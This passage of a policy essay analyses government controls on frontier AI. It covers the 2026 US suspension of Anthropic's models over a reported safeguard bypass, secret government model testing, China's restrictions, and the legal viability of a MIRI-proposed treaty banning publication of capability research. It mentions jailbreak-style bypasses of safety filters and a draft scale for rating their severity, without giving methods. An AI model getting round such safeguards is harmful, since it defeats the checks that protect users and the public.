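Reddie describes what crosses the border in these cases as "access to capability rather than possession of technology". This difference weakens one of the best arguments for prior restraint. Judge Warren stopped Morland's article partly because nobody can take back a published secret, but a developer can withdraw access. Anthropic could watch for misuse, block an account or change the safeguards, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Officials can therefore wait for better evidence before restricting a service than before stopping a publication, although an attacker who has already obtained a working tool will keep it.

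The same feature makes an order against a service much more effective than one against published files. Courts blocked Defense Distributed's gun files, but other websites kept offering copies. When Anthropic switched off its models, no user had a copy. People using the models to repair software also lost access, which matters because the same skill helps both attackers and defenders.

### How the suspension ended

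The government backed down in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. About 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day.

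Anthropic had called the reported bypass minor, but in the meantime it had trained a new filter, which it said stopped the bypass in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. According to the Financial Times, Lutnick's letter said that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. The government ended the order without defending it in court.

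The order still gives officials leverage over other developers. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI launched the model with restricted access but said such a process should not become the long-term default. Officials got this restriction by asking for it, as they did with Bethe's article in 1950, so OpenAI had no order to challenge.

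Anthropic is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow (its uplift), how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A shared scale would give officials a firmer basis for action than a telephone call. But the same bypass would score lower each year as existing tools improved.

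### Tests that the public cannot see

The government is equipped to test whether a model can do something that its rivals cannot. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, examines models before their release and used to publish assessments. In June 2026 National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told it to stop publishing while they carried out a new executive order on AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

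This restricted the government's own publications, but it affected the argument over Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that CAISI's researchers had tested Fable's safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI could not publish its own assessment to confirm or correct that claim.

Some secrecy may be justified, since a report that a model is unusually good at attacking a certain kind of system might attract people who would misuse it. But CAISI could publish a conclusion without the methods. Britain's AI Security Institute found weaknesses in the new OpenAI and Anthropic models, and the companies listed them in their published safety documents. Transformer noted that these documents listed none found by CAISI.

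The pause has lasted well past the summer. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported in November that the centre, which has since changed its name, was still not publishing its research and had no permanent leader. Two former officials told AP that the government had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office.

The rules for testing are also secret. The June executive order called for a voluntary system in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before its release. On 4 August officials described the resulting framework to the main AI companies. Xinhua, citing American media, reported that the framework covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber capabilities, and that the White House does not intend to publish it. If companies and officials disagree about what counts as state of the art, outsiders cannot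 check who is right.

Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for it, as Hale (2026) reported on 3 September in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. Within two weeks the government had produced 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out, according to Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. The group's lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, said it would keep pressing for the document. Press accounts of the framework are unlikely to help the group much, because they are not official disclosures.

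Officials have already described the framework to the companies with the strongest reason to stay just below a threshold, even though they might fear that publishing the threshold would show developers how to do so.

### China's plans and the nuclear comparison

China may also restrict access to its best models. According to Nakanune.ru's *Китай засекретит передовые разработки ИИ*, a Russian summary of a July 2026 Reuters report, the commerce ministry met the country's largest AI developers and told them that such limits were in the national interest. Officials were considering whether to treat unauthorised transfers of AI technology abroad as a threat to national security, with heavier penalties, but had not settled the details. The summary adds that since 2023 China has been tightening its control over what its scientists publish abroad, which makes it one of the few governments reported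 to be restricting AI papers as well as models.

American companies were still adopting Chinese open-weight models in November. If China does stop new releases, American developers will lose some of their best evidence that a capability is already available. Copies of the older models would still circulate, so marginal risk would still be measured against them, but that baseline would rise more slowly.

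On 30 June, the day Lutnick lifted the controls on Anthropic, AFP reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe had compared the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons. He supported strict control and warned that others might steal American technology and use it against the United States, according to Antipov's *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка* (2026).

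The comparison works better for models whose weights are unpublished than for those whose weights are public. A country with a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, which is scarce and can be tracked by inspectors. R Street Institute argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints of this kind. Published weights have none, apart from the widely sold hardware needed to run them. A model that stays on its developer's computers is easier to control because everyone who uses it has to go through one company. That control protects much less once somebody publishes the weights of a model that is nearly as good.

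## Could a ban on publishing dangerous AI methods survive in court and work?

Governments have so far mostly not restricted AI papers, but some researchers have asked whether governments could keep dangerous methods secret, meaning the algorithms and training techniques that make AI models more capable. A law requiring this secrecy would have to survive in court and delay other people's work long enough to matter.

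### What the proposals would forbid

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examined how American courts might treat a law that let agencies classify AI research. The law would cover both private and government researchers, and anyone who published classified results would face penalties like those for leaking other secrets. It would aim to keep dangerous methods from malicious users and foreign rivals. Mark and Scher used the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent but did not specify which methods should be secret.

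The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher works, has proposed something much broader. Its researchers fear that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt, possibly for decades. Governments would forbid anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and would monitor training runs above 10²². They would also restrict research on:

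- training methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train a model across scattered computers that inspectors would miss
- the manufacture of AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

An international body would decide which of this research to allow under monitoring and which to prohibit. Governments would have to stop everyone in their territory from doing prohibited research, and the draft also forbids funding, teaching or publishing it. Research on particular uses of AI, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues left the penalties to each country but thought they might have to be severe. They suggested that governments consider treating some deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as crimes against humanity.

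The treaty restricts research because better methods would gradually undermine its limits on computing. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. Their draft would let people keep clusters of up to about 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips without monitoring. Such a cluster would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual progress, the same capability would take a twenty-seventh of the computing, so the cluster could reach it in about 27 days. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, cites estimates as high as a factor of 60 a year. At that rate, one year of progress would cut the time from two years to about 12 days.

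In most disputes over weapon designs, officials feared a reader who would misuse the text. MIRI also worries about law-abiding researchers who read a paper, improve on the method and publish the result, because each improvement lets more people build dangerous models. A publisher can still reply that a particular method is already known, but that doesn't address the next method, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

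### Would a court let the government stop a paper?

A paper that explains a method is speech, so the First Amendment would apply. Mark and Scher expect it to protect academic papers, and probably company research too, though perhaps less strongly. The Third Circuit's February 2026 ruling on gun files changes little here, because its test applies to computer code. But the judges denied that all information is speech, so a government lawyer might compare a bare table of training settings to the aeronautical charts that other courts have treated as products. That comparison would be much harder to make for a paper that explains why a method works.

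To stop someone from publishing a classified paper, the government would have to enforce the classification, usually by asking a judge for an injunction. Mark and Scher call such an injunction a classic prior restraint, and think the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. They are probably right that a judge would start with this test, as Judge Warren did in 1979.

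The government would find it hard to show that a paper on AI methods met this test. Readers would have to obtain chips and data and train a model before anyone could misuse it, so the harm would be neither direct nor immediate. The government could more plausibly call the harm irreparable, because nobody can take back a published method.

Mark and Scher think a court would want hard evidence, and they wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. Since then, models have become much better at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the government could now offer stronger evidence of some dangers. But proof that a finished model is dangerous does not show that a particular paper would help someone build one.

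A specific statute would improve the government's chances in court, as the Atomic Energy Act did before Judge Warren. The government would still have to defend the statute as constitutional even if the United States joined MIRI's proposed treaty, because a treaty cannot take away First Amendment rights.

Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish, which would avoid the special rule against prior restraints. But a law that singles out certain subjects must usually still pass strict scrutiny, under which the government must show a compelling purpose and a narrowly tailored restriction. Mark and Scher discuss Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a group from teaching conflict resolution to designated terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that those organisations were about to attack the United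 States.

Mark and Scher applied *Holder* to the release of models, but government lawyers would surely cite it for papers too. It is a weaker precedent there because the group in *Holder* wanted to teach particular terrorist organisations, whereas an author who posts a paper is addressing everyone.

### Would code get the same protection?

Mark and Scher also expect the First Amendment to protect the code that researchers write to train and run models, because people write it in readable languages, discuss it with one another and learn many of the techniques at university. The Third Circuit has since made that prediction less certain by requiring publishers there to first show that their code communicates ideas.

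Code that accompanies a paper would probably qualify as protected speech if its author could show that other researchers read, checked and adapted it. A package that lets users train a model with a single command, without ever reading the code, would be harder to defend.

If the code is protected, how strictly courts review a restriction depends largely on the government's reason for it. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny when officials object to what a program does, and Mark and Scher note that judges have often upheld such restrictions. In 2008, for example, a judge upheld an engineer's indictment for exporting nuclear simulation software.

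The gun files that New Jersey bans do harm when a printer follows them, but according to MIRI, a training method does much of its harm when other researchers learn it and build on it. A ban on AI methods adopted for that reason would restrict code because of the ideas it teaches, so a judge might well apply strict scrutiny instead.

Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government would struggle to show that the ban reduced harm if the same method appeared in a paper it could not suppress.

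### Are model weights easier to restrict?

Model weights would probably get the least First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher argue that researchers do not discuss a model's numbers one by one, and that weights instruct a machine instead of expressing ideas to people. They compare weights to object code, and say that the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection in Bernstein. Bernstein does not support that claim, because the majority expressed no opinion on object code.

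The Third Circuit's test better supports their conclusion, because people learn very little by reading a file of weights. A developer could reply that scientists study weights to find out how models work, and could offer evidence that it released them for that purpose. The ruling leaves unclear how much research use would be enough.

A restriction on weights might also limit what people can say with a model. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text a person produces with a model. They still expect courts to allow a licensing system for model releases if it has clear standards and prompt decisions, lets applicants go to court, and makes the government justify each refusal. The encryption rules in Bernstein lacked several of these safeguards.

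So the government would have the most legal freedom to restrict weights, which help people with few skills the most. That suits a government worried about terrorists, but it is less useful to MIRI, because new methods would undermine the treaty's computing limits even if nobody published weights.

### Who would have the power to classify?

No American agency has clear authority to classify private AI research. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI is such a matter. They also think the Defense Production Act would be a poor substitute for a new law, because its purpose is to help the government obtain supplies. Scher and colleagues suggest that existing export controls could help contain restricted research. But the Commerce Department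 excludes published technology from its controls, which would let most authors avoid them.

An agency with the right powers might still be too slow. Mark and Scher explain that the White House budget office can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the office can take up to another 90 days to review the final version. These stages alone could take 240 days, and a rival might find the method in that time.

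Congress could exempt the agency from these steps, or define in advance which subjects are secret, as it did for Restricted Data. Mark and Scher favour exemptions, but ending public comment would remove a check on a power that judges already distrust.

### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

MIRI also cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but AI methods differ from nuclear secrets in ways that matter to both judges and those who would enforce a ban.

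| | Nuclear weapons | AI methods |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory definition | A list of subjects, such as weapon design and the production of special nuclear material | Would depend on how much a result advances general capabilities |
| Proof of harm | The weapons had destroyed two cities before Congress passed the first law | Some evidence about finished models, but little that ties a particular method to a catastrophe |
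| Scarce material | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Large numbers of advanced chips to train leading models, but few chips for much of the research |
| People who know the field | Much of the expertise was inside a secret government project | Thousands of experts in private companies, and millions of people with basic knowledge |

The legal definition of Restricted Data is very broad, but a reader can usually tell whether a paper is about bomb design. It is much harder to tell whether a paper will lead to more capable AI. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper that mainly tested it on translation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A reviewer in 2017 might have exempted the paper as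 research on a particular use of AI.

The treaty would let officials change the definition as the field developed. This flexibility would be useful, but American courts are suspicious of licensing systems that give officials too much discretion. It would also recreate the problem that Norris Bradbury saw in 1946. Researchers could ask the international body whether an idea was prohibited, and learn from a yes that it was promising.

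Chips resemble plutonium more than algorithms do. Scher and colleagues report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips of the type used for AI, and that one Dutch company makes a machine essential to producing them. But research often needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips for about half the innovations used in two leading open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

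There are few enough leading researchers that monitoring them is conceivable. Scher and colleagues counted 2,708 people listed as contributors to models from six companies. Allowing for other companies, they estimated that about 5,000 researchers work at the top developers. But they also put attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000, and the number of people with basic technical knowledge of AI in the millions. When Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act, the government already controlled the main secrets, whereas a ban on AI methods would start after companies and universities had published much of the field.

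### How long would a secret last?

The gap between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how much lead time a ban might provide. Scher supposes that the open-source community is perhaps several months behind the leading companies. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

These estimates compare whole developers or models, and a developer that knows the methods may still be behind because it lacks chips. A secret method could therefore spread faster than the gap suggests. It could also spread more slowly, because open developers learn from published papers and a ban would keep some of those papers from being published.

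Some methods would be easier to rediscover independently than others. If a small experiment can show that an idea works, thousands of people might find it. Other ideas help only in large training runs, and Scher cites evidence that several of the most important innovations are of this kind. A ban on publishing these methods would probably delay rivals longer, because few organisations can afford the experiments.

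AI systems might also rediscover what companies withhold, which is a serious objection to long-term secrecy. Scher expects them to be doing a large share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect. A laboratory with capable AI systems could test many guesses about a missing method without finding any document that describes it. But these experiments also need chips, and researchers disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would slow them.

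A ban on publication also does little to stop people from taking what they know to a new job. Scher notes that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect, and an employee can explain one to new colleagues in a conversation. Scher and colleagues propose that governments monitor the employment of people who have worked on restricted research. They cite as a precedent a centre established in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate.

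Foreign publication is the main weakness of an American ban. Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Qwen and Moonshot, have published papers on their models with 168 to 199 named contributors each, and an American order could not stop them from publishing more. China's own publication controls might, but no agreement with the United States requires China to use them. MIRI's proposed treaty would cover both countries, though Scher and colleagues concede that there is not yet the political will for it.

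A short delay may still be valuable when progress is fast. If the computing needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, six months of progress reduces it by a factor of about 1.7, or nearly 8 if the annual fall is sixtyfold. One secret method would account for only part of that reduction. AI systems that speed up research may shorten the time before rivals rediscover a method, but they also make each month of delay more valuable to someone trying to prepare.

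This argument strongly supports delaying publication if someone will use the extra time, but only weakly supports keeping the methods secret permanently. Scher accepts that withholding algorithms and data would delay restricted projects at first, but would not provide continuing assurance that they had not advanced.

MIRI hopes to lengthen the delay by making the research itself illegal. Scher guesses that worldwide effort on leading AI research would then fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative. The reduction would also depend on catching secret state programmes, and Barnett notes that governments might refuse to let inspectors into classified research sites.

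Leading companies already keep many methods secret for commercial reasons. Scher and colleagues could find confident estimates of the computing used to train a model for only some notable models, because the data were not public. Developers can therefore work without publishing everything, and a ban would fall most heavily on universities and companies that publish openly. Even the secretive companies publish some of what MIRI wants to restrict. Barnett reports that leading developers and smaller groups continue to publish research on training models across scattered computers.

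### The cost to safety research and public scrutiny

Secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check whether AI systems are safe, and they already check too little. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave acceptably by human standards. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Navaie was the only person to assess the papers. With a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as about 28%, but the practice is evidently not common.

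A ban would also have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. Four of the ten papers concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method can make a model both safer and more useful, so officials could reasonably classify an improvement to it as either kind. If they restricted the improvement, fewer safety researchers could use or test it.

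Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their restrictions might have to be fairly broad within AI. Scher also warns that governments could misuse the enforcement tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. A company might cite a secrecy rule to avoid explaining how it trained a model, and the public could not tell whether the rule required it to stay silent.

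A ban on publication could make a treaty harder to enforce. Scher suggests monitoring AI papers the way the International Atomic Energy Agency studies open scientific literature when checking what countries are doing. If governments banned publication but failed to stop the research, inspectors would lose some of their best evidence of it.

### Less drastic controls

Review committees could examine dangerous projects without banning whole subjects. Scher suggests that researchers in high-risk fields could either register their plans before starting, much as medical researchers seek approval for studies on people, or submit their results before publishing them. Reviewing plans avoids the problem that officials faced with Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, which reached them only after he had announced his results. But reviewers would have to predict what an experiment might find, which Scher admits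 is inherently difficult.

A compulsory committee that could refuse permission to publish would impose a prior restraint, and would need the legal safeguards required of a licensing system. A voluntary committee would avoid most of the constitutional problems. The closest precedent is the National Security Agency's voluntary review of cryptography papers, but that field had only a few dozen researchers, while AI has thousands. Many of the people best qualified to review AI papers work for competing companies, so a committee would need members without a commercial interest. It would also need a short deadline, so that it could not suppress a paper by doing nothing.

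Staged disclosure would give the details to some readers first and publish them later. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure for safety research, with a procedure for settling disputes over information hazards. These are professional rules and would not give the government a new power. Navaie's test of a scoring system for papers does not show whether the disclosure rules would keep a dangerous method from spreading.

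The bird flu case showed how hard it is to choose who should receive the full version. The choice is easier if the details will become public after a few months, because researchers left off the list would only have to wait. A fixed release date would also suit a lead time measured in months, and officials would have to justify any extension.

Governments could also restrict the use of a method without restricting the paper. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs on large monitored clusters and reject runs that use unapproved new methods. Scher and colleagues would allow only approved methods, possibly from a list, in the medium-sized runs that the treaty permits. A list of approved methods reveals less than a list of forbidden ones, because it can consist of widely known techniques. People could still use the forbidden methods on unmonitored chips.

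This makes controls on computing hardware the most important alternative. Barnett recommends that governments track existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and keep chipmaking concentrated in a few places. Small users could rent computing power from large data centres, which are easier to monitor than thousands of separate buyers. Mark and Scher say hardware falls outside the First Amendment, so these controls would avoid the main legal objection to banning papers.

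Small clusters would remain a problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, but might struggle to find clusters of fewer than 100. Better methods would let those small clusters do more and more, which is why Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months. Hardware controls and restrictions on weights might be enough for a government that wanted only to slow the spread of dangerous models, but one that wanted a halt lasting decades would eventually have to decide whether and how to restrict papers.
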